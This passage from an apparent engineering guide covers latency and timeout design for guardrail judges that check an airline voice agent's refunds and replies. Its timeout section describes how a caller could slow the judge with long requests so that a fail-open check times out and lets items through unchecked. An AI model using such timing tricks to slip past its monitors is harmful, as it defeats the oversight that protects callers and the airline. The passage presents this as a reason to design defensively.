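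A filler also mustn't promise anything that the check may still block, so "One moment" is safer than "I'm sending your refund now".

### One refund under three designs

Suppose a verified caller asks for her $180 fare back, and the airline makes these assumptions:

- The agent needs 0.3 seconds to notice that she has finished and transcribe her words.
- The model takes 0.8 seconds to write the refund call, and another 0.8 to write the first sentence of the reply.
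- The payment takes 0.4 seconds, and producing the first sound takes 0.2.

Without any check, she hears the answer after 2.5 seconds. The first design sends both the refund and the reply to a large judge, which takes 7.9 seconds each time, like GPT 5.4 in PolicyGuard. The second checks the refund with the counter, which needs 0.1 seconds to fetch the day's total, and the reply with a small judge, which takes 0.3 seconds. The third is the same, except that the agent plays a recording of "One moment" as soon as the counter allows the refund.

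| | Large judge | Counter and small judge | The same, with "One moment" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check on the refund | 7.9 s | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Check on the reply | 7.9 s | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| Caller hears something after | 18.3 s | 2.9 s | 1.2 s |
| Caller hears the answer after | 18.3 s | 2.9 s | 2.9 s |
| Answer, if the first reply fails the check | 27.0 s | 4.0 s | 4.0 s |

The first design is unusable on the phone. In the second, the checks take only 0.4 of the 2.9 seconds, so a faster model or payment system would help the caller more than a faster check. The third brings the first sound close to the one-second target without changing when the answer arrives.

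The length of the filler phrase also affects the wait. At 2.5 words per second, "One moment" ends 2.0 seconds after the caller stops talking, and the answer follows 0.9 seconds later. "One moment while I put that through" lasts 2.8 seconds and ends at 4.0 seconds, which delays the answer by 1.1 seconds. The longer phrase makes sense only when the airline expects a slow payment.

The small judge's 0.3 seconds is also a best case, because a judge that fast may not apply R3 and R4 accurately enough. The airline has to test this on its own replies.

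### When a check runs out of time

A judge that is fast on average can still be slow in some cases. In the tests of hidden-instruction leaks, Llama Guard's first token took 0.10 seconds on average, but at least 0.33 seconds in the slowest 5% of cases. The harness therefore needs a time limit and a rule for what to do if the judge hasn't given a verdict by then.

Letting an item through when a check doesn't finish in time is known as failing open. The conversation continues, but the item goes unchecked. Suppose a judge misses 5% of violations and fails to answer in time for 1% of items. Failing open raises the overall miss rate to 0.99 × 5% + 1% ≈ 6%. The rate could be much higher if someone is trying to get past the check, because a caller who finds that long, rambling requests slow the judge down can use them to make it time out.

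Stopping the item is called failing closed. Security engineers have recommended this default for decades, and Tallam's architecture follows it. But failing closed also blocks honest callers. If the same 1% of checks timed out and each call had 20 checked steps, about 18% of calls would have at least one time-out. If the judge went down for an hour, no caller could get anything that needs its approval during that time.

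The airline can set different rules for different actions and replies. A refund should fail closed, because a late refund does less harm than a wrong one, and the agent can offer to pass the caller to an employee. A free-form reply should fail closed too, but the harness can replace it with a fixed sentence such as "I'm sorry, that's taking longer than usual", which needs no check and keeps the conversation going. Failing open is easier to justify for a rule about tone or wording, where a violation doesn't harm the caller.

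The harness must also ignore a verdict that arrives after the time limit. Suppose the check on a $180 refund times out and the agent tells the caller that the refund hasn't gone through. If the judge approves it two seconds later and the harness then pays, the agent's statement becomes false. If the caller has meanwhile asked again, the harness may also attempt a second payment. R2 would stop that payment because the $360 total is over the cap, but two $90 refunds would both go through. Each proposal should therefore expire at its time limit, and a new attempt should start with a new check.
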